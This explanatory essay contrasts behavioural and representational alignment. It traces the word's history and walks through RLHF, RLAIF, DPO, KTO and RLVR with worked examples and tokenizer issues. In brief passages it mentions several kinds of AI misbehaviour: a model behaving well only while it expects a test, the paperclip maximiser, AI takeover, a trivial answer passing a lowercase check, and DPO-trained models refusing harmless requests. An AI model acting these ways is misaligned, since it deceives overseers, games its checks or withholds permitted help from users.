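# Two meanings of "alignment" in machine learning: aligning what a model does and aligning how it represents things

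## What "alignment" means in each field

"Alignment" has two established meanings in machine learning. In the training of chatbots and similar systems, it means behavioural alignment, which is making a model's outputs fit people's preferences, follow written principles, or pass a check for correct answers. In the study of how models encode information, it means the degree to which two systems' internal codes agree, or the work of making them agree, and is usually called representational alignment. For example, "this tokenizer is text-aligned" can be true in the representational sense without implying anything about behavioural alignment.

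A tokenizer cuts an input into the units a model reads and writes. *Vision as a Dialect* (2025) introduces one for images, called TA-Tok, which matches image units to the vectors a language model uses for words, so that a single model can both interpret and produce pictures. *QLIP* (2025) uses "text-aligned" for another image tokenizer, which learns from accompanying text as well as from rebuilding the pixels. In both papers, alignment concerns how image representations relate to text. It doesn't imply that the systems were trained on human judgements or would refuse a dangerous request, as readers familiar with AI safety might assume. Likewise, a company that calls its assistant aligned is not making a claim about the assistant's tokenizer, which training on human judgements normally leaves unchanged.

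### One sentence inside a language model

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next unit of text is, given the text so far. Following a short sentence through one helps show where the two senses of "alignment" apply. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) uses the example "John seems happy today."

The tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens, here the four words and the full stop. Tokenizers often break rarer words into pieces. Each token has a number in the vocabulary, the complete list of tokens the model can read or write. The number for "happy" picks out one row of a large table, and that row is the token's embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers). In Mistral 7B, a small language model, the vector has 4,096 numbers. Training tends to give tokens with related uses nearby vectors, so distances between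 embeddings can reflect similarity. At this point "happy" has the same vector in every sentence.

That changes in Mistral 7B's 32 layers, each of which revises the vector at every position using the positions to its left. After a few layers, the vector at "happy" also depends on "John seems", and it would be different if the preceding words were "nobody seems". A representation is a pattern of internal activity that a system forms in response to an input, usually a vector like this one.

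At the end of the stack the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Xiao and Zhu append a question to the sentence, asking whether it is grammatically correct, and the model answers "Yes" if that continuation is the most probable one. For an input $x$ and an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens,

$$\Pr(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

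so each token's probability depends on the input and on the answer so far. The model seen as this rule, from a context to probabilities, is the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, and where a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A language model's actions are tokens.

Behavioural alignment aims to change a model's outputs by making some answers more probable and others less so. This may involve adjusting numbers throughout the model, but "John seems happy today." still splits into the same five tokens afterwards. Representational alignment concerns the stages before the output, including the embeddings, the vectors in the layers and sometimes the vocabulary itself. The two can vary separately. In a simple network, an engineer can stretch the internal vectors along one direction and have the next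 layer undo the stretch. Every output stays the same, but the distances between representations change, and many measures of representational alignment depend on those distances.

### How the word moved

Xiao and Zhu open their chapter on alignment with the term's older meaning. In traditional language processing, it refers to linking corresponding elements of two sets, such as the words of a Chinese sentence and those of its English translation. They add that the term now more often means fitting a model's outputs to human expectations.

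The older usage goes back at least to 1993, when Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, defined a "word-by-word alignment" between two sentences that are translations of each other. Their five statistical models each assign a probability to every possible alignment of a sentence pair, and an algorithm then looks for the most probable one. The University of Washington's *MT Alignment* lecture slides include an easy example, "nous acceptons votre opinion" and "we accept your view", where the words match in order. In a harder example, the French sentence opens with "en vertu de les nouvelles propositions" and the English sentence ends with "under the new proposal". An aligner has to match these phrases despite their different positions, and it leaves both texts unchanged.

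A decade later the things to match were whole data sets. Ham, Lee and Saul started from the observation, in *Learning High Dimensional Correspondences from Low Dimensional Manifolds* (2003), that very different collections of data can vary in the same few underlying ways. Suppose someone photographs a teapot and then a shoe on a slowly turning table. Each photograph has thousands of pixels, but within each set only the angle changes, so the pictures trace out a simple curve (in general, a low-dimensional manifold) in the space of all possible images. The shared curve suggests which teapot picture goes with which shoe picture. A later general form of manifold alignment looks for two maps, $f$ and $g$, that send the data sets $X$ and $Y$ into one common space and minimise

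$$\mu \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_i)-g(y_j)\rVert^2 + (1-\mu)\Big[\sum_{i,j} S^X_{ij}\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_j)\rVert^2 + \sum_{i,j} S^Y_{ij}\lVert g(y_i)-g(y_j)\rVert^2\Big].$$

$W_{ij}$ is 1 where two items correspond and 0 elsewhere, and the $S$ terms measure how similar items are within each set. The first sum pulls corresponding items together, the bracket keeps similar items within each set close, and $\mu$ sets the balance between the two. This is representational alignment, though it was not yet called that.

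Value alignment, which has a separate origin, is the idea that an AI system should pursue what people intend or value. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in an essay for Edge that a machine can be superb at maximising its utility function (a numerical score over outcomes) and still make decisions that look stupid to humans if that function "is not well aligned with human values". His example is a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paper clips, and which sets about converting all available matter into them.

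It is unclear who first used the word this way. In the discussion thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a participant from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, recalls Russell suggesting the term to the institute in 2014. Another participant asked Russell, who denied coining it. The institute's drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November. A second thread, *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, mentions a little-cited 2002 conference paper on "value alignment" by Shapiro and Shachter. According to the MIRI participant, the institute deliberately dropped "value" from the phrase because it did not want people to equate learning human values with the whole problem.

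"Alignment" then became the name of a stage in building a language model. Xiao and Zhu's textbook divides the process into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and alignment, in which developers fit it to instructions and preferences. Others call the training in that second stage post-training. The textbook also counts a good prompt as a "training-free form of alignment", so by this usage anyone who rewords a request to get a better answer is aligning the model.

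None of the older uses died out. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) is about aligning classical texts with their translations, and it cites a finding that GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model, failed at word alignment when given whole documents. A model that is aligned in the newest sense can still be bad at word alignment, the oldest sense. *VoT* (2026) is about matching image tokens to the meanings of language. *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (2024) combines two senses by using an automatic word aligner to supply the preferences that train a language model to translate better. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) warned that outside its own context the word could be confused with bilingual alignment.

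### Agreement between representations

*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a review that spans cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, gives the standard definition of the representational sense. It defines representational alignment as the degree of agreement between the internal representations of two or more information-processing systems, such as two neural networks, a network and a brain, or two people. The review also lists other names for the concept, including latent space alignment, conceptual alignment, representational similarity and "model alignment". The last name is confusing because a chatbot developer would take it to mean something else.

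The definition includes no standard of good conduct, so two models can be closely aligned even if both are wrong or dangerous. It also makes alignment a matter of degree between particular systems, so calling a system "aligned" is incomplete without saying what it is aligned with and how closely.

Muttenthaler and colleagues sort the research by three aims, the first of which is measuring. Researchers show the same stimuli to both systems, change neither system, and compute how similar their representations are. This works even when the representations have nothing obvious in common, such as 4,096 numbers and a brain scan, because researchers can compare the relations between stimuli instead of raw values. For example, they can check whether both systems treat a dog and a wolf as similar and a dog and a teapot as dissimilar. One common method lists the similarity of every pair of stimuli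 for each system and correlates the two lists. Neuroscientists use such measurements to judge which network best models a region of the brain, and cognitive scientists use them to compare how different languages organise meanings.

The second aim is bridging, which means bringing the representations into a shared space where they can be compared directly. Researchers typically leave both systems unchanged and learn a projection for at least one of them. Neuroscientists do this to pool brain scans from different people. In machine learning, researchers usually start with a trained image model and a trained text model, and project their vectors into a shared space so that a user can prompt with either images or text.

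The third aim, increasing alignment, involves changing at least one of the systems itself. For example, engineers train a small "student" network to resemble a large "teacher" network that needs more computation, and cognitive scientists adjust vision networks to predict human judgements better.

The distinction between bridging and increasing alignment is less clear than the scheme suggests. The review describes an experiment in which most unmodified vision models agreed poorly with people's judgements of similarity, until researchers learned a linear transformation from the models' representations to the human similarity space. The review counts this as an increase in alignment. But a linear transformation applied to a finished network is also a projection, and the network itself need not have changed. A reported increase in alignment could therefore mean either that the model works differently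 or that researchers have found a better way to read it.

Whether closer representations also bring closer behaviour is a question the review leaves open, and there is evidence on both sides of it.

### What a model does and what it wants

People working on model behaviour disagreed about the meaning of "alignment" before anyone applied the word to tokenizers. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay on the term's history, traces the disagreement to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 did not follow instructions, but a user who typed a list pairing "Strawberry" with "Fraise" and "Orange" with "Orange", and then "Apple" with a blank, could expect "Pomme". The model could already translate, and post-training added a disposition to do so on request. Researchers began to call this alignment, meaning "getting LLMs to do what we want". The essay argues that this differs from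 getting them to want to do what we want.

A model's behavior can be worse or better than its aims. A model with good intentions can fail because it lacks the ability, and a model with other aims can behave well as long as it expects a test. Preference data and most evaluations record outputs, so they are direct evidence of what a model does, but what it wants has to be inferred. The essay concludes that a developer who calls a model aligned is reporting how it seems to the developer. That conclusion is harsh, but it fairly describes what output tests alone can support.

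It also separates intent alignment, where the AI behaves as its user intended, from value alignment, where it acts according to the user's values. Intent alignment is enough for a translation app, but an agent that acts unprompted on someone's behalf needs much more.

Peli Grietzer (2024), in *The problem with the word alignment*, counts six problems that go by the name:

- preventing a takeover by AI agents
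- making AI reasoning intelligible to people
- getting systems to solve tasks as specified
- protecting human agency
- teaching advanced agents a human utility function
- securing good long-term outcomes for society

He observes that many mainstream researchers regard progress on task reliability as alignment work, while people who worry about AI takeover dismiss the same papers as ordinary capability research with a safety label. A commenter on his essay thinks the word doesn't apply to language models at all, because they are tools without goals, and nobody would call an axe aligned with the person swinging it. That view is easier to defend for a model that answers one prompt than for one that works through a long task as an agent.

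Even people who use "alignment" only for a model's outputs disagree about what the outputs should be aligned with. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compares "alignment" to what political theorists call an empty signifier, a term with no fixed referent that each group defines for itself. Its survey of usage finds models described as aligned to standards, wants, motives, intents, expectations and goals. Anyone who collects training data has to settle the question somehow, and projects settle it differently, so models trained on their data would be aligned with different things. One public chatbot comparison asks visitors only which answer is better. OpenAI's WebGPT project gave its contractors a video and detailed instructions so that their judgements would agree. An Anthropic study of harmful outputs deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let the participants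 decide.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They gathered the papers by following citations to four well-known works on, or closely tied to, learning from human preferences. This choice of sample accounts for some of the reliance on preferences, but it less easily explains the missing definitions.

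Another commenter on Grietzer's essay makes a case for keeping the word as it is, comparing it to "ethics", which covers everything from theories of moral truth to rules for allocating donor organs and still tells a listener something useful about what a person studies. Someone replying in the same thread accepts the need for an umbrella term but points to a machine-learning workshop that used "alignment" mostly to mean task reliability. They argue that once a wider community has learned the word that way, people talk past each other.

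Both are right, about different uses of the word. "Alignment" works as a label for a field because such a label only has to narrow down the subject. It works less well as a verdict on a particular system, because someone who hears "this model is aligned" has to guess which of the six problems has been solved. The comparison with ethics also doesn't extend to representational alignment. Grietzer's problems belong together because each concerns what AI does to or for people. Whether image tokens sit close to word embeddings is a different kind of question, even if the answer sometimes helps with one of the six.

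### Four questions for any claim of alignment

Adding a qualifier such as "behavioural" or "representational" avoids the worst of the confusion. Stating what changes, what it has to match, what stays fixed, and how researchers measure success avoids most of the rest. Announcements most often leave out what stays fixed, which readers need to know to tell whether a model has changed or researchers have found a new way of reading an old one. The measure also matters because a high score on one kind of match is not evidence of another kind unless someone has tested the link.

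| Case | What changes | What it has to match | What stays fixed | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word alignment in translation | The proposed links between words | The real correspondences between two texts | Both texts | Agreement with links that people drew by hand |
| A student network learning from a teacher | The student's representations | The teacher's representations | The teacher | Similarity of the two, or the student's accuracy on a task |
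| Preference training of a chatbot | The policy | People's choices between answers | The tokenizer and vocabulary | How often judges prefer the new answers |

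## Training a language model on preferences while its tokenizer stays fixed

Preference training makes a language model more likely to give the answers that people, or a stand-in for people, judge better. The best-known methods are RLHF, RLAIF, DPO and KTO, and a related method, RLVR, rewards correct answers instead. They differ in where the judgement comes from and how training uses it. None of them changes the tokenizer, and some of their calculations would fail if it changed.

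In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on post-training, Lambert uses the prompt "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase." One candidate answer begins "the ocean covers most of our planet" and has no capitals. The other is nearly the same text with ordinary capital letters. A person or another language model can compare the two answers, or a few lines of code can check for capitals. Below, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the lowercase answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the capitalised one (the loser).

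### RLHF: a reward learned from people's choices

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three stages. Developers first train the model on good example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They then have it write pairs of answers and ask people to pick the better answer in each pair. Finally, they use those choices to train the model by reinforcement learning.

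People can't score every answer the model writes during that last stage, so a second network, the reward model, does it for them. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Developers often build it from the fine-tuned model by adding a layer that produces the number. To fit it, they assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

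$$\Pr(\text{labeller picks } y_w) = \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the two answers. If the lowercase answer scores one point above the other, the formula predicts that a labeller picks it 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\phi$ to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only differences count, so adding five points to every answer to a prompt would change nothing.

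The reinforcement learning stage then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the average reward of answers that the policy $\pi_\theta$ generates to prompts from a data set $\mathcal{D}$. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over those answers. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, and it grows as the two diverge. A larger $\beta$ strengthens the penalty. Without the penalty, training could push the policy towards text unlike any the reward model was trained to score, or towards a single high-scoring answer. Krishnamurthy (2026), in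 *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, compares the penalty to an elastic band.

The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$. The reward model's parameters are fixed by this stage, and the reference model's are fixed throughout.

The reward model's single score has to reflect many influences on a labeller's choice. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the labeller's psychology and culture and the interface they used. The usual justification for a single scale is a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which applies to people whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions. Lambert argues that labellers' preferences meet essentially none of these conditions, since they drift over time,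 depend on framing and can be circular. Even on the ocean prompt, a labeller who likes the rhythm of the capitalised answer may choose it despite the instruction, and the reward model will learn from that choice too.

### RLAIF: another model makes the choice

Human comparisons are expensive, so reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses comparisons from a language model instead. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) put a text and two candidate responses into a prompt that ended with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=". They then read the probabilities that the labelling model assigned to the tokens "1" and "2". The order of the responses biased the result, especially with smaller labelling models, so they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results to get a soft label, such as 0.6 to 0.4. A reward model learns from these labels, and the rest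 of the process has the same objective as RLHF and updates the same networks.

Human judges preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to those of the fine-tuned starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the RLHF model's summaries. Neither method beat the other in a direct comparison. In a dialogue test, judges rated 88% of the RLAIF model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

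Because people did the final judging, this is good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones for summaries and short dialogues. It is weaker evidence for tasks where the labelling model has a consistent bias. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLAIF as using an AI proxy for the probability that a human prefers one answer, and treats the effect of the proxy's bias on later learning as a key question.

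Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. Instead, the labelling model rates each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each. In the test of helpful dialogue, the labelling model and the starting policy were the same network. Judges still preferred the trained version to the starting policy 66% of the time, so the model had improved by learning from its own ratings.

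### DPO: no reward model and no sampling

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy straight from a stored list of preferred and rejected answers. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the RLHF objective. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises that objective is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big).$$

In other words, the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But the equation also works backwards, giving the reward in terms of the policy:

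$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels, leaving a loss that contains nothing but the policy and the reference model. It depends on each answer's log-ratio, which compares the answer's probability under the two models:

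$$\rho(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

For one stored pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big),$$

and training minimises its average over all the pairs. Only the policy changes. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has been running for a while on the ocean pair. The lowercase answer has a log-ratio of $+2$, so the policy gives it $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the probability that the reference model does. The capitalised answer has a log-ratio of $-1$, which makes it about 0.37 times as probable as before. The margin is $0.1 \times (2-(-1)) = 0.3$, $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.574, and the loss is $-\log 0.574$, or about 0.554. At the start of training the policy and the reference model were identical, both log-ratios were zero, and the loss was $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.693.

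Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update's weight is proportional to $\sigma$ of minus the margin, a value that has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.43 in the example. The weight is larger for pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model produce degenerate text.

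The example also shows a weakness in DPO. Log-ratios of $-1$ and $-4$ give the same margin of 0.3 and the same loss, but the policy has become less likely to write the preferred answer than it was at the start. The lost probability has gone to answers outside the comparison. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, saw a pronounced fall in the preferred answer's probability when they used DPO to train the open model Gemma-2 for safety. Across eight families of models, DPO did very well at preventing harmful outputs, but the models refused more harmless requests and wrote worse answers. In their tests on Llama 3.1, quality collapsed with $\beta$ at 0.01, and they cite earlier work in which DPO performed best near 0.1. They were promoting a rival method and ran DPO with default settings, so careful tuning might narrow the gap between the two methods. The fall in the preferred answer's probability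 is harder to attribute to poor tuning, because the loss permits it.

### KTO: one answer, one verdict

Many products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer rather than a comparison between answers. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a loss for such labels. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO treats the lowercase answer as a desirable example and the capitalised one as undesirable, and either could appear in the data without the other.

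With $\rho(y)$ again standing for an answer's log-ratio, the loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\rho(y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable,}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho(y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable.}\end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind of example counts, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of them applies. The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of how far the policy has drifted overall from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. To estimate it with little compute, Ethayarajh and colleagues pair prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. If training raises a desirable answer's probability only through a crude change that shifts everything, $z_0$ rises too and the loss barely improves. With both weights at 1, $\beta$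 at 0.1 and $z_0$ at 0, the log-ratios from the DPO example give losses of about 0.450 for the lowercase answer and 0.475 for the capitalised one, both down from 0.5. As in DPO, training changes only the policy.

On models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, even though it learned from what looks like a weaker signal. With one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still outperformed DPO after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable examples. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 40.0% to 53.5%. Ethayarajh and colleagues still concluded that no single loss is best everywhere.

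### RLVR: a check replaces the judge

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) pays for answers that pass an automatic test. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, introduced the name along with a family of open models. They kept the RLHF objective and put a verification function where the reward model had been:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if correct,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

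They set $\alpha$ to 10 and used about 30,000 prompts. Half were maths problems with known answers, and half were instructions with constraints that code can check, like the ocean prompt. The lowercase answer to that prompt earns 10 and the capitalised one earns nothing. The single word "water" would also earn 10, because the code checks only for capital letters, so only the KL penalty discourages that kind of answer.

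PPO trains both the policy and a value model, which estimates the expected reward partway through an answer. During this training, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model's score rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 81.1% to 82.4% on a test of checkable instructions, while its average on six safety tests fell from 87.2% to 85.5%. Safety also fell at 70 billion parameters but rose at 405 billion, so these runs show no consistent effect on safety. When Lambert and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, average scores across all tests usually fell, which suggests that optimizing too hard for even a correct reward can distort a model.

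Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), another common choice for this kind of training, does not use a value model. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) describes how GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers pass and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of about $+1.73$ and each failing one about $-0.58$. Training then makes the passing answers more probable and the failing ones less probable. If all eight pass, the advantages don't distinguish between the answers, so the model learns nothing from the prompt.

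### Where the tokenizer enters

A language model's actions are tokens, so its vocabulary is the full list of actions it can take. It assigns no probability to tokens outside that list. In the university lecture *Alignment*, Sala (2025) defines the states as all sequences of tokens. *DéjàQ* (2026) sets up RLVR the same way, with each new token appended to the context. "The" and "the" are separate tokens in most vocabularies, so learning to obey the ocean prompt partly means moving probability from one to the other.

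The tokenizer matters again when training compares the policy with the reference model. An answer's probability is a product over its tokens, so the log-ratio in all these formulas is a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})}.$$

Each term makes sense only if $y_i$ is the same token for both models, which is always true when the second model is a frozen copy of the policy. Nobody can compute the exact KL divergence over all possible answers, so implementations of the reinforcement learning methods estimate it token by token from the answers the policy samples, as Krishnamurthy and Cherednichenko and Klypa both describe.

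Now suppose the reference model had a different tokenizer, and take the word "restless". The policy splits it into "rest" and "less", with probabilities 0.10 and 0.60. The reference model splits it into "re" and "stless", with probabilities 0.20 and 0.15. Multiplying gives 0.06 for the whole word under the policy and 0.03 under the reference model, so the policy makes the word twice as probable. That comparison is sound. (Strictly, either model could also spell the word with other tokens, so these are the probabilities of each tokenizer's standard split.)

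If we compare the tokens position by position, the first ratio compares "rest" with "re", and the second compares "less" with "stless". The first ratio, 0.10 to 0.20, therefore doesn't show that the policy has become less likely to produce the start of the word. The two log-ratios add up to the right total, but neither compares the two models on the same piece of the word. If the reference model used three tokens, one of them would have nothing to be compared with.

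The methods therefore depend on a shared tokenizer to different degrees:

| Method | Signal for the ocean prompt | What training updates | Comparison with the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | A person picks the lowercase answer | The reward model, then the policy (plus a value model under PPO) | Usually token by token |
| RLAIF | A language model gives the lowercase answer the higher probability | The same networks as in RLHF | Usually token by token |
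| DPO | A stored pair with the lowercase answer marked as preferred | The policy | Whole answers |
| KTO | A thumbs-up for one answer or a thumbs-down for the other | The policy | Whole answers |
| RLVR | Code finds no capital letters | The policy (plus a value model under PPO) | Usually token by token |

A reward model or verifier can read finished text and return one score, so it can use any tokenizer. DPO and KTO need only the probabilities of whole answers, so in principle their reference model could also have its own tokenizer. Methods that assign credit within an answer need more than a single score or probability for the whole answer.

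### Carrying preferences across tokenizers

A developer may want a small model to learn from a larger one that has already had preference training. If both come from the same family, they probably share a tokenizer. If their tokenizers differ, the token-by-token signals don't match. *CTPD* (Cross-Tokenizer Preference Distillation; Nguyen, Phi and colleagues, 2026) supplies a mapping based on characters.

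The method finds spans in the original text where a run of teacher tokens and a run of student tokens cover exactly the same characters. If the teacher splits "restless" into "rest" and "less" and the student splits it into "rest", "l" and "ess", there are two spans, "rest" and "less". With the splits in the earlier example, the only span is the whole word. A span's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the two models can be compared span by span. The mapping has no parameters to learn. It resembles word alignment in translation, which also links parts of two sequences without altering either.

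The training loss has the shape of DPO, but each answer's log-ratio is now a weighted sum over its spans $p_i$:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i \log\frac{\pi_\theta(p_i\mid x,p_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p_i\mid x,p_{<i})}.$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned teacher, whereas ordinary DPO would use a frozen copy of the student. The weights $w_i$ come from two further versions of the teacher. Nguyen and colleagues trained the first with DPO and the second with the preferences reversed. In a preferred answer, a span gets more weight when the first version assigns it a much higher probability than the second does. Only the student's parameters change in the final stage.

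Nguyen and colleagues argue that mismatched tokenizers make it impossible to compute the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. This is true of the token-level weighting in TIS-DPO, the earlier method they extend, and spans are a neat way around that problem. But the log-ratio can still be computed for whole answers, as the toy word shows.

The experiments used about 63,000 preference pairs, with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 as teacher and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as student. The student's average over six benchmarks was 62.99 before any training, 65.64 after DPO, 66.16 after TIS-DPO and 67.42 after CTPD. Three existing methods for distilling across tokenizers, which don't use preferences this way, reached at most 64.58. With a smaller teacher and a 1-billion-parameter student, CTPD scored 43.26 and TIS-DPO 42.60. The gains were uneven, and on MMLU, a broad test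 of knowledge, CTPD scored slightly below TIS-DPO in both pairings.

When Nguyen and colleagues used the student as the reference model and kept everything else the same, the larger student's average fell to 65.27, lower than with plain DPO. The character mapping is therefore useful mainly because it makes it possible to use a stronger teacher in the formula. Random weights lowered the average much further, to 54.80. The researchers drew those weights from between $-1$ and 1, so roughly half were negative and would have pushed training in the wrong direction on their spans.

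The benchmarks cover commonsense reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and arithmetic. None uses a person or a judging model to choose between answers, and none tests refusals. CTPD's stated purpose is to transfer "human-aligned behavior", but the results mostly show a more capable student. Having people compare the student's answers with those of a DPO-trained model would test the claim more directly.

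### What "fixed" leaves free to change

Training can change a model's internal representations even when its tokenizer stays fixed. The same text keeps the same token numbers, but the vectors assigned to those numbers can change. Krishnamurthy lists the embedding matrix among the model's learned parameters, together with the weights of every layer and the output layer. If training updates all parameters, the vector for "ocean" may end up slightly different even though its token number is the same. Developers can also train only a small set of parameters and freeze the rest. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried KTO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, and the two versions scored about the same.

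The vocabulary isn't always completely fixed. Chat models need markers that show where each turn begins and ends, so some developers add a few special tokens before or during fine-tuning, and each new token needs an embedding. The tokenizer still splits ordinary text the same way. Special tokens can matter a good deal in training. In the Tülu 3 runs, an answer that didn't finish with the end-of-text token received a penalty of 10, as large as the reward for a correct answer.

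Some researchers train the tokenizer itself, using reinforcement learning to decide where token boundaries should go. This is separate from training a chatbot to change what it says.

### Whether training on correct answers is alignment

RLVR shares its objective with RLHF, but its reward comes from a check that may not reflect anyone's preferences. Researchers disagree about whether to call RLVR alignment.

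Those who count RLVR as alignment can point to the mathematics. Krishnamurthy places RLVR beside RLHF and DPO under "Alignment Training" and writes all three as the same problem, maximising a reward without straying too far from a reference model. On this view, they differ in where the reward comes from and how the optimisation works. *f-GRPO and Beyond* likewise treats RLVR and preference training as "two alignment regimes", and *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) has "verifiable-reward alignment" in its subtitle.

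Almost anyone would count some uses of RLVR as alignment. *Self-ReSET* (2026) describes training a reasoning model with a safety verifier, which gives a reward of 1 if the final response is safe and isn't a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm can be the same one that trains models on arithmetic. But "verifiable" means something weaker here, because a safety verifier applies somebody's judgement of what is safe, whereas the right answer to an arithmetic problem doesn't depend on who is asking.

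The case against counting RLVR as alignment starts from the purpose of alignment. Sala teaches the two in separate lectures and says the goal of alignment is to produce outputs that users like better. Lambert makes a similar distinction, in which RLVR relies on a correct answer and preferences are for cases without one, such as which of two poems is better. A model could become much better at competition mathematics with no change in whom it would help or harm. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) assumes this division when it presents RLVR as a way to improve reasoning without making a model less safe. It would be odd to ask whether RLVR damages safety if RLVR were alignment by definition.

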